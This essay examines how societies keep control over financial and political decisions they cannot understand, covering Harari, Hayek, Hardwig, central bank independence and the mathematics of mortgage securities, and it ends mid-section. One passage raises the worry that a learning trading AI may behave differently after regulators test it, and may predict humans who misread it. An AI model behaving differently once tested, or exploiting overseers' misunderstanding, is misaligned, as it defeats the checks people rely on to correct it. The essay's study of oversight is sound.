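# Keeping human control of finance and politics that people no longer understand

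## Delegating a decision and losing the ability to understand it

Most people live with financial and political decisions that they could not explain. A central bank committee sets the interest rate that influences their mortgage payments, and officials apply rules to them that few citizens have read. People have mostly tolerated this because they assume that someone understands the decisions and that someone else can hold that person to account. AI systems now do a growing share of the work in trading, lending and administration, and economists, historians and philosophers have started to ask what would happen to human control if no expert understood the decisions either. Much of the evidence comes from before AI, when people were already handing decisions to parties whose reasoning they could not follow.

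At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 22 January 2026, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who was chairing a session with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, asked how universities could keep humans thinking. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), she said that people's critical faculties may waste away if "we keep abdicating our decision-making" to AI, including financial decisions, and that she already saw signs of this in students who relied too heavily on ChatGPT. Harari replied that humans still think better than AI for now, so teachers can still tell students to use their own judgment. He was more concerned about a later stage, which he thought could come within ten years, when AIs have built a financial system that they understand and people do not. Humans would then be like horses, which can see one person hand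 them to another "for a few shiny gold coins" but cannot understand what money is.

So Harari never quite answered Tracey. She was worried that people who could make a decision themselves would get out of practice, while he was describing a system they couldn't understand however much they practised. The two problems are easy to confuse because both begin when a person lets a machine decide. People who are out of practice can take the work back and relearn it, but they can't relearn a subject for which humans lack the concepts.

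Harari had made the argument before, in May 2024, at the innovation summit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024) quotes him as saying that "maybe one percent of the population really understands how the financial system works". He asked what happens if the number falls to zero, and thought it would be the end of democracy, since so much of politics consists in holding someone to account for the economy.

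Harari's one percent is a guess that he hedged himself. He cited no survey and did not say what a person would have to know to count as understanding finance. The guess still shapes the argument in a way he did not spell out. If 99 percent of people already don't understand finance, then democracies have managed so far without a public that does. Any protection they have must come from the small minority who understand it and from the arrangements that make that minority answer to everyone else. On that reading, a fall from one percent to zero would matter far more than an earlier fall from, say, ten percent to one.

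### What a delegation requires

A person can hand over a decision without knowing how the other party will make it, and still keep control of it. For example, someone who gives her pension savings to a fund manager (economists would call her the principal and the manager her agent) may have no idea how to value a bond. But she sets the aim, which is steady growth with the money available at sixty-five. She can judge the result by comparing her statement with what a cheap index fund earned. She can ask why the manager sold her bonds in March, and she can take her money elsewhere. A decision is delegated when someone hands it to another party but keeps these four powers.

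Recent writing on AI agents emphasizes the power to take a decision back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns software that acts for people on their online accounts, defines a delegation right as revocable and limited in scope, and treats a grant that the user cannot revoke as closer to a transfer of the account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that tasks differ in how easily anyone can check the result and how far anyone can undo the effects. It gives a mathematical proof as an example of a task that is easy to check, and a financial trade as an example of one that is irreversible. In a market, then, taking a decision back usually prevents further trades but does not undo those already made.

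People can also hold these powers on paper without having them in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI decision support in organisations, uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. When a system picks the options and frames the trade-offs, a manager may sign every decision and have little real say in any of them. The pension saver would be in the same position if she could only choose among three portfolios that her fund manager had drawn up, with no outside index to compare them with.

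In politics, voters are supposed to keep the power to choose the aims. Harari told the IMF's magazine in December 2024 that institutions of experts should establish the facts, and that everyone's wishes should then count equally in deciding what to do, whether or not they have a doctorate in economics. This division works only if the experts can establish the facts, and he expects them to fail at that in finance.

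The horse has almost none of these powers. It did not set the aim of the sale. It cannot ask why its owner accepted five coins, because it has no concept of a price. It can bolt or throw a rider, which may spoil one transaction, but it cannot take back a decision it never held. The only power it partly has is judging the result, since it can presumably tell a good stable from a bad one. But it cannot connect the new stable with the coins, so it learns nothing about the sale. Loss of comprehension is this condition in a whole society, where nobody living under a system, expert or not, has the concepts needed to judge what it does.

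### Where the comparison with horses fails

Unlike horses, which never had the concept of money, people have an understanding of finance that they could lose. They invented money, bonds and central banks, wrote the law that governs them, and keep whole university departments to study them. People would also have to choose to let AI-designed instruments into their markets, whereas horses never chose to let humans handle their sale. In his Davos speech, Harari asked the leaders in the room whether they would open their financial markets to devices that humans cannot fully understand and so do not know how to regulate, or would block them and cut themselves off from the American financial system.

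Unlike horses, people also have auditors, courts and newspapers. Harari told an audience at the BIS that good institutions were the only real protection against the most dangerous potential of AI, The Sociable reported. That view is slightly hard to reconcile with the horse comparison, because institutions rely on people who can recognise a breach.

He has a partial answer to these points. In a later talk, *The next 50 years*, he said that horses' lives depend on inflation and market valuations, though horses do not know that a financial system exists. He predicted that the share of people who understand high finance could approach zero within a decade. People who built the early versions of a system may not be able to follow the later ones if AIs design everything in between. And the freedom to refuse a new instrument matters less when refusing means losing access to the largest capital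 market in the world.

Harari's claim that such instruments would be beyond human capacity is a forecast, and he points to no existing example. His reasons are that AI works at great speed, never rests and can handle harder mathematics, but these are mainly advantages over an unaided brain. People studying an AI-built market would have computers and AI systems of their own. That help might restore their understanding or only give them one more thing to take on trust, and the comparison with horses does not show which.

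One part of the comparison does hold up well. The horse sees the coins change hands, and nobody hides anything from it, but it still cannot understand what is happening. People can also fail to understand a process when every step is in the open. This kind of opacity is different from secrecy, and disclosure, the usual remedy for secrecy, does not fix it. A regulator could publish every parameter of a trading model, and the public, and perhaps the regulator itself, would understand the model no better.

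### Nobody ever understood the whole

A more serious reply to Harari is that people have always lived in the situation he fears. On this view, no one has ever understood the financial system, and the economy has run anyway.

In his classic paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the premise that the knowledge an economy needs is "not given to anyone in its totality". It is scattered among many people. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this month, and an estate agent knows of an opening that will be gone by Friday. No planner could collect all this in time, and much of it would be lost if it were turned into statistics.

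Hayek used tin to show how prices let people adjust to events they know nothing about. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive and sends their users looking for alternatives. The adjustment spreads through the whole economy, though hardly anyone involved knows what started it. Hayek thought it very significant that they do not need to know whether the cause was the new use or the closed mine. He quoted with approval the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that civilisation advances by adding to the "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Hayek added that people constantly use symbols and rules whose meaning they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not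 have. He considered the price system one of these, which people had stumbled on and learned to use without first understanding it.

Hayek's argument seems decisive against the view that control requires someone who can survey the whole economy. It is less clear that it answers Harari's example of the horse. The manufacturer who cuts back on tin does not know why it has become expensive, but he knows what a price is and what tin does in his factory, and he will soon find out whether the substitute works. Harari is imagining an economy in which nobody has some of the relevant knowledge, whereas in Hayek's economy the knowledge is scattered but each piece of it is known to someone.

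Forty years later the philosopher John Hardwig applied a similar idea to the theory of knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. If person A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B has a good reason to believe it too, even if B could not do the research or assess A's evidence, and might not understand it. Hardwig drew the uncomfortable conclusion that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a layperson who insists on checking everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers.

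Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something second-hand, without having the evidence or even fully understanding the claim, or in such cases only the community as a whole knows it.

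Hardwig set limits on deference that bear directly on Harari's scenario. A chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, because knowing who believes a claim doesn't establish that it is true. Laypeople can defer rationally only if they have some way to tell who the experts are. They are also badly placed to catch an expert who is biased or lying, whereas the expert's peers will catch this because they can test the argument itself.

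An AI system whose reasoning no human can follow has no human peers. The chain of reliance would run from voter to minister to regulator to machine. Other AI systems might serve as its peers, but people would then need a reason to trust them. Hardwig's argument shows that it is reasonable to rely on what one does not understand when someone in the chain does, but it gives much less support for such reliance when nobody does. In *On epistemic dependence*, Shevchenko (2024) raises a related worry that people who accept the thesis uncritically may open a gap between knowledge and understanding.

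### What it takes for a group to understand

To say when that gap matters, we need a definition of understanding that people can actually meet. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier offered one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) at the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, the annual meeting of central bankers in Wyoming. By his definition, someone understands a thing, relative to a question, if their picture of it gives an answer that no deeper and correct account would overturn.

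The formal version is short. A question fixes a quantity *a* that one wants to know, a set of changes in the world under which the answer has to stay valid, and a tolerance ε within which two answers count as the same. Let *M* be a person's picture of the system and *M′* any correct refinement of it, meaning the same picture with more of the true detail filled in. The person understands the system for that question if, for every such *M′* and every change *i* in the set,

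‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a forecaster notices that house prices in a city follow mortgage rates. Her rule may predict next year's prices well while banks keep lending on the same terms. It may fail if the government changes those terms, because it doesn't include the reason prices followed rates. She understands prices well enough to forecast them under the current terms, but not to predict the effect of a policy change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, and Brunnermeier built it into the definition by making such changes part of the question.

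Harari's one percent therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which question those people can answer. A household may understand what a rise in interest rates will do to its own mortgage, but hardly anyone understands what the failure of a large clearing house would do to pension funds abroad. Brunnermeier acknowledges that, under this definition, a refinement that overturns a person's answer proves they did not understand, but nothing can prove conclusively that they did.

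In collective understanding, each member of a group understands part of a subject and has good reason to trust the others for the rest. Brunnermeier sets two conditions for that trust. At least one member must understand each part, and there must be institutions that let people evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. Individuals seldom check an expert's claim themselves and rely instead on credentials, peer review, regulators and courts. That reliance is justified only if someone in the network can notice when things go wrong. This is close to Hardwig's requirement that the chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence, but it adds a person whose job is to check.

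Brunnermeier uses aspirin as an example. Makers began selling it in 1899, and doctors learned what it did from clinical observation and statistics. Society already understood what mattered to patients about aspirin when the pharmacologist John Vane gave a deeper account of how it works in 1971. According to Brunnermeier, Vane's discovery did not change how doctors prescribed it.

The evidence at the end of Hardwig's chain can be a record of results rather than knowledge of a mechanism, as it was when doctors tested aspirin. Brunnermeier argues that those tests worked because the drug's effects were stable. Aspirin does not adapt to its circumstances, pursue a strategy or fabricate evidence about itself. Regulators who tested financial AI the same way, without looking closely at how it works, might learn less from the results, because a trading system that learns may behave differently after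 the test or once other traders respond to it. Human traders adapt too, but people have had centuries to learn what other people are like. Brunnermeier's larger fear is what he calls asymmetric understanding, where an AI agent can predict people who systematically misread it.

### Meaningful human control

Understanding a system is different from controlling it, and control has its own literature. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political and legal debate on autonomous weapons (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). It means control that prevents responsibility gaps, situations in which a system acts and no moral agent is responsible. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most developed account of it, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

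They start by distinguishing control from having a person present. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. A person can also control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, so a human need not approve each action.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and would respond differently if the reasons or the facts were different. A system can produce good results without doing this. Researchers once trained an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A bank's lending model could fail in the same way. If it rejects an applicant because of her postcode, and would still have rejected her if her income were twice as high,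 it does not track the reason a lender is supposed to care about, even if its overall record on bad loans is excellent.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone is competent at something and acts in good faith, yet there is still a responsibility gap. The same gap could arise in a bank, with modellers in place of the programmers and a risk committee in place of the commander.

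Tracing therefore requires some understanding. A society that no longer understood its financial system could not have meaningful human control over it, almost by definition, however well the system behaved. In a benign version of Harari's future, AI-run finance might respond faithfully to human needs, and so meet the tracking condition, even though no human could understand it. Someone who cares only about outcomes might accept that, but nobody would be well placed to notice if the outcomes began to change.

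Tracing requires only modest understanding, though. The responsible person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, but need not be able to explain its inner workings. A doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 would have qualified, even though nobody yet knew how the drug worked. Meaningful control also does not guarantee that anyone uses the system well. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon is in control of it, which is why a court could convict him.

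### Four questions for each case

Control can fail at several separate points, and it helps to ask about them one at a time. Four questions will do for cases as different as an interest-rate decision and a computer chess game:

- Who understood the system? The answer may be a group, and it has to say which question they could answer about it.
- Who could judge the results? This may be someone who has no idea how the system reached them.
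- Who could stop the system, or reverse what it had done? A right that exists on paper counts for little if its holder depends on the system for the information needed to use it.
- Who could obtain reasons and redress? These are often people who delegated nothing, such as a borrower whom a bank has refused.

People can keep some control over things they don't understand. In 1950 nobody could have explained how aspirin worked, but clinicians could judge its effects and any patient could stop taking it. A patient harmed by a bad batch could sue the maker without understanding the chemistry.

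## Central banks: interest rates decided by experts

Monetary policy is probably the most important decision that democracies have deliberately handed to experts. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, which soon affects mortgages, business loans and the exchange rate, and then prices and jobs over the next year or two. Until the 1990s, finance ministers in many countries set this rate themselves. In the model that emerged after inflation fell in the 1980s, the state owns the bank and the government appoints its leaders, but those leaders run monetary policy independently to keep prices stable (Allen, 2022, *Models of Central Banking*).

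### Why governments gave up the decision

A finance minister who lacked expertise could have hired economists and taken their advice. The main argument for giving up the decision altogether was about temptation, and the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon put it into a simple model in 1983. Let π be inflation, and πᵉ the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages. If inflation turns out higher than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while and firms hire more people. Suppose the government wants to minimise

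*L* = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where the first term is the harm from inflation and *b* is the value the government places on the extra jobs. Once workers and firms have agreed on wages, the government does best by choosing π = *b*. But they can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of *b* and set wages to match. The surprise disappears and so do the extra jobs, and only the inflation remains. Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because a government that people believed would gain by breaking its promise.

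In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing interest-rate decisions to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In this model, that person has a smaller *b*, and inflation falls without any loss of jobs. This works only if the government can't easily take the decisions back. The pension saver loses nothing by being free to dismiss her fund manager at any time, but a government with the same freedom would gain little from an independent central bank, since everyone would expect it to step in before an election. The government still needs a way to take the decisions back, but using it must be difficult.

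### How the Bank of England's mandate works

In May 1997, days after Labour won the general election, the British finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Parliament made this law the following year.

The government sets the Bank of England's aim. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Treasury defines price stability. It first set a target of 2.5 percent inflation, and since December 2003 the target has been 2 percent on the consumer price index.

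At the Bank of England, a committee of nine sets the interest rate. It originally had the governor, two deputy governors, two members whom the Bank appointed after consulting the Chancellor, and four outsiders whom the Chancellor appointed. The outsiders must have relevant knowledge and experience, according to the Bank's *The BoE Act*, and a Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote. Each member has one vote, and the governor can be outvoted, as Mervyn King was in August 2005 when a majority cut rates.

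The committee must then explain itself. It publishes its minutes and each member's vote, and since 2015 has done so on the day of the decision. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again. King wrote the first letter in 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 percent. The letters had become routine by October 2022, when inflation reached 11.1 percent. A letter carries no penalty, so its force depends on whether anyone reads it and objects.

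The government can also take the decision back. Section 19 of the Act lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, direct the Bank's monetary policy by order if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply. No government used this power in the financial crisis of 2008 or in the pandemic.

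The arrangement gives ministers and Parliament all four powers that delegation requires. Citizens hold these powers only through the people they elect, so it matters how much those people know.

### What MPs and the public know

Positive Money, a British group that campaigns for banking reform, has twice commissioned the firm Dods to ask MPs where money comes from. Commercial banks create most money. When a bank grants a mortgage, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, and when the borrower repays the loan, that money disappears.

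In July 2014 Dods asked 100 MPs whether a set of statements were true or false. One was that banks add to the supply of money by lending, and that the supply shrinks again as people pay off their loans. Positive Money's *Only 1 out of 10 MPs understand that banks create money* (2014) reports that 12 percent correctly called this true, 64 percent called it false and 24 percent did not know. 71 percent also wrongly agreed that only the government has the authority to create money, including the electronic money in bank accounts. Dods repeated the survey online with 50 MPs between June and August 2017, and 15 percent got the statement about loans right while 62 percent got it wrong (Positive Money 2017).

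The second poll is too small to show whether MPs had learned anything. Positive Money highlighted a party gap, with 19 percent of Conservatives correct against 5 percent of Labour MPs, but in a sample of 50 MPs, the Labour figure represents about one person. The statement about loans also combines two claims, and the group that paid for the polling wanted to show that MPs were ignorant. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because most of the MPs who gave a definite answer in 2014 held a mistaken view of money. Only 12 of those 76 were right, when guessing would have produced about 38 correct answers.

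How much this matters depends on what the MPs need to judge. Under Brunnermeier's definition, understanding is relative to a question. An MP who is wrong about bank deposits can still see that inflation is 6 percent when the target is 2, and ask the governor why. The same MP would struggle to judge whether a credit boom is building, or whether the Bank should buy government bonds with newly created money (quantitative easing). Such MPs can oversee the Bank reasonably well in ordinary times, but less well in a crisis.

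The public may not even know what central banks are trying to achieve. In a survey of Dutch households published in 2015, Carin van der Cruijsen, David-Jan Jansen and Jakob de Haan found that people knew little about the European Central Bank's objectives. Those who knew more had more realistic expectations of inflation. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber found that only a minority of American households knew that the US Federal Reserve was aiming for inflation of about 2 percent, and many thought the target was far higher. People who don't know the target can still notice that food has become expensive, and they can take cues from a party or newspaper they trust, as voters often do on technical questions. But they can't tell whether the bank is meeting its target.

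### Whether delegation lowered inflation

The best-known early evidence came from a 1993 paper by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which ranked 16 rich countries by the independence of their central banks and compared their economic performance from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks. It averaged 7.6 percent in New Zealand and 8.5 percent in Spain, whose banks were among the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside, as the theory had predicted.

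A correlation among 16 countries can't establish the cause. Adam Posen argued in the same year that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the law itself might do little. In 2008 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that central bank reforms had the most effect where constraints on politicians were moderate. Where constraints were weak, politicians could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, there was less bad policy to correct. A more favourable 2020 study by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation across 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, and that the effect was stronger in more democratic countries.

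So independence probably lowers inflation, though by less than the 1993 comparison suggests, and it seems to depend on other institutions that make politicians respect it. Independence did not prevent the inflation that began in 2021. In the United States, inflation had been above the Fed's target for five years by September 2026 (Angeloni 2026, *Three Lessons from Jackson Hole for Governments and Central Banks*).

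### The political choices inside a technical decision

Even a central bank that hits its target makes choices that look political. Higher rates hurt people with mortgages and help people with savings. When inflation is at 6 percent, the committee must also decide how fast to bring it down, and a faster return usually puts more people out of work. *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, a legal history from the Bank of England, refers to the worry about transferring responsibility to "unelected technocrats".

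Tax Research UK's blog post *Is the Bank of England really independent* (2025) argues that independence was meant to deny politicians a say, so that bankers could decide what was best for the public, or perhaps for themselves. It also argues that the Bank is less independent than it appears, because the Chancellor can override it. Both complaints could be fair, though they seem to conflict. If no Chancellor dares to use the override, the Bank still makes the decision.

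Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank until 2013, gave the most developed reply in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He accepted that delegation to people whom voters cannot remove needs a special justification, and he set conditions for it:

- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it, and society's preferences about that goal are fairly settled.
- Politicians would find it hard to keep to the policy if they held the power themselves.
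- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and a community of experts outside the agency can debate how it uses them.
- The agency does not have to make big choices about the distribution of wealth or about society's values.
- The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole.

Tucker also wanted the law to say in advance what happens when an emergency pushes the agency to the edge of its mandate.

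Ordinary rate-setting meets these conditions fairly well. The goal is a numerical target, most people dislike inflation, and plenty of economists outside the Bank of England can criticise its decisions. Quantitative easing is harder to defend. The Bank eventually held £895 billion of bonds, and its purchases tended to raise the prices of assets owned mostly by richer households. The Treasury had agreed to cover any losses, so taxpayers carried the risk. The polls of MPs also raise some doubt about the last condition. Tucker's reply works for a narrow mandate, but someone still has to decide when a distributional choice has become too big for the Bank, and the Bank's own staff are best placed to notice when that happens.

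### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

American law has no equivalent of section 19. The president can't overrule an interest-rate decision, but he appoints the governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to 14-year terms and can remove them "for cause".

President Donald Trump has pressed for lower rates. The Standard's *Warsh Fed holds rates steady* reports his view that they would help the housing market, boost the economy and make government borrowing cheaper. Delegation is supposed to keep short-term gains like these from influencing the decision. In August 2025 he tried to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. She denies the allegations and argues that he wants to force the Fed to cut rates.

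On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while she challenges her removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court ruled five to four that a governor must receive notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect. It rejected as too lenient the government's definition of "cause", which covered any concern the president might have about a governor's conduct or competence. It also rejected Cook's definition as too stringent, but did not fully define the term itself. The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protections at the Federal Trade Commission, which leaves the Fed as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents can remove senior executive officials at will.

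The ruling left Trump free to try again with proper procedure. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook, as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other people he chose for government posts. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook has declined to attend the hearing, which the administration set for 14 December.

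The public can judge the British override more easily than the attempt to remove Cook. A Chancellor who used section 19 would have to claim an economic emergency and win a vote in each House, and everyone would know who was responsible for the new rate. The charge against Cook concerns a mortgage, although the policy at stake is the interest rate. If presidents could replace governors this way, rates might change without any elected politician having to defend the change.

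So far the Fed has not done what Trump wanted. He chose Kevin Warsh as its chair expecting rate cuts, but in September 2026 Warsh's committee voted unanimously for the first rate rise in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). In October, six days before the midterm elections, it held rates at 3.75 to 4 percent. Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack wanted another rise (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The votes suggest that the Fed's independence has held, though outsiders cannot know whether the threat of removal has influenced other members.

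### A quieter Federal Reserve

Warsh has also changed how much the Fed tells people. At his first meeting, in June 2026, he cut the Fed's statement from 341 words to 132 and removed any hint about future decisions (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). He also declined to add his own forecast to the dot plot, a chart the Fed publishes four times a year to show where each policymaker expects rates to go (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). In October he reduced the number of meetings and said that some would deal only with strategy (Central Banking, 2026, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*).

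Warsh (2026) defended the change in his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*. He argued that hints about future rates, known as forward guidance, make officials reluctant to change course and may have slowed the Fed's response to inflation in 2021. They also create what he called a hall of mirrors, in which traders watch the Fed to decide what to buy, the Fed watches market prices to learn about the economy, and both may miss what is happening in the economy itself. (Some economists now worry that AI traders will be better at predicting central banks than central banks are at predicting them.) Warsh also refused to commit to a rule linking rates to economic data, because economists' knowledge "just doesn't extend that far". He wants people to judge the Fed by whether it delivers stable prices and full employment.

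In *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics*, Mueller (2026) reported an objection from Posen, now president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, that deciding at the last minute and without transparency is a way of "avoiding accountability for your past mistakes". In Rugaber's article, David Andolfatto, a former economist at the St. Louis Fed, was happy to lose forward guidance but wanted a contingency plan in its place, so that people would know how the Fed meant to respond to shocks.

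Warsh makes the stronger case on forecasts, because a bank can decline to predict its next decision and still fully explain its last one. His case for judging the Fed by results is weaker, because inflation also depends on events the Fed doesn't control. Between March and June 2026, Fed officials raised their forecast for year-end inflation from 2.7 to 3.6 percent, largely because of the war with Iran and its effect on fuel prices. Someone who saw only the inflation figures could not tell how much of the miss was due to bad luck and how much to bad policy. The British open letter is meant to explain this. Warsh reviewed the Bank of England's transparency in 2014, and in 2015 the Bank began publishing its minutes on the day of the decision.

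### Judging a central bank without knowing its models

A British voter who has never seen an economic model can compare the inflation rate with the Bank of England's 2 percent target. This comparison is useful because the Office for National Statistics, not the Bank, calculates the rate. It would be less useful if politicians could pressure the statisticians. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces American consumer price data, after a weak jobs report.

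When inflation misses the target, voters need other experts to judge the central bank's explanation. Some of these experts work at the central bank itself. Three regional Fed presidents voted for a rate rise in July 2026, and Warsh told reporters he had asked for "a good family fight", according to KRDO. This protection fails when the experts make the same mistake. In 2021 most central bankers expected inflation to pass quickly. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2023 that a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the errors at the Bank of England and other central banks. Voters could see prices rising, but for a while few experts told them that policy was wrong.

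The powers to dismiss central bankers and override their decisions protect the public only if politicians must use them openly and give a reason that concerns monetary policy. If politicians can use them easily or under another pretext, they again face the temptation that led them to delegate interest rate decisions. But the powers must be usable, because otherwise the public cannot correct a bank that keeps failing.

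Redress is the weakest part of the arrangement. The Supreme Court held that Cook must have notice and a hearing before she can lose her job. A British family that loses its home after a series of rate rises can read the committee's reasons in the minutes and vote against the government that set the target, but it cannot appeal or claim compensation.

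## Mortgage securities before 2008: products their buyers could not read

In the years before 2008, investors bought hundreds of billions of dollars of American mortgage securities that few of them could have assessed, largely because a rating agency had graded the securities AAA, its highest grade. They handed over their judgment with much less care than Parliament did when it gave up control of interest rates, since Parliament wrote down the aim and arranged for people to check the results. Harari has cited the crisis that followed the mortgage boom as a precedent for the AI-run finance he fears, but people designed these securities.

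### Turning risky loans into safe claims

A bank that makes a mortgage can wait thirty years for repayment or sell the loan. In a securitisation, it sells several thousand loans to a separate company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for the loans by selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides these claims into ranked classes called tranches. The most junior tranche takes the first losses and offers the highest return, while the most senior loses nothing until the tranches below it are worthless.

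*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) demonstrates the effect with two loans. Each loan pays $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens 10 percent of the time. The junior claim pays $1 only if both borrowers pay. The senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior claim fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and the senior claim with probability 0.1², or 1 percent. The loans are no safer than before, but half of the money is now in a claim that is one-tenth as likely to fail as either loan.

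That 1 percent depends on two estimates, and the first is the default rate. If borrowers really default 20 percent of the time, the senior claim fails 4 percent of the time, so doubling the default rate quadruples the risk. The second is how far the loans tend to default together. Let *p* be the default rate and *ρ* the correlation between defaults, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The senior claim then fails with probability

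*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10 percent, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1 to 2.8 percent. At a correlation of 1, the risk is 10 percent, so the senior claim is no safer than a single loan.

Junior claims are harder to sell to cautious investors, so bankers pooled them and ranked new claims on the pool. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into tranches, and a CDO-squared is a CDO whose pool consists of tranches from other CDOs. Suppose a banker takes the junior claims from two separate pairs of loans, where each junior claim has a 19 percent chance of failing, and creates a new senior and a new junior claim on them. The new senior claim fails only if both old junior claims fail, which happens 0.19², or 3.6 percent, of the time, so it looks much safer than the original loans even though it is built from claims riskier than those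 loans.

| Chance that the claim fails | Independent loans, 10% default rate | Independent loans, 20% default rate | Loans that always default together, 10% default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Junior claim | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| New senior claim, from two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |
| New junior claim, from two junior claims | 34% | 59% | 10% |

Re-pooling can also make a senior claim riskier than the loans behind it, which a single pool can't do. Suppose each pair has one loan from Miami and one from Las Vegas. Defaults in the two cities are independent, but borrowers in the same city always default together. The two junior claims then always fail together, and the new senior claim fails 19 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as an ordinary loan.

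### How small errors grew

Real pools were much larger, and the errors in them grew faster. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. They gave each bond a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, a risk that would earn it a rating just below investment grade, and assumed that investors would recover half their money after a default. They set the correlation between defaults at 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The senior tranche took only losses above 12 percent of the pool and earned a AAA rating, so 88 percent of each pool of mediocre bonds became top-grade securities.

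Coval and colleagues then built a CDO-squared from the middle tranches of the 40 pools, which covered losses between 6 and 12 percent and had the lowest investment-grade rating. Everything in the CDO-squared above the first 6 percent of losses earned AAA, including its middle tranche. But when they raised the bonds' default rate from 5 to 7.5 percent, the CDO-squared's middle tranche fell to the lowest investment grade. At 10 percent, it lost half of its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale. The senior tranches of the original pools lost only about 0.01 percent of their expected payoff at that rate.

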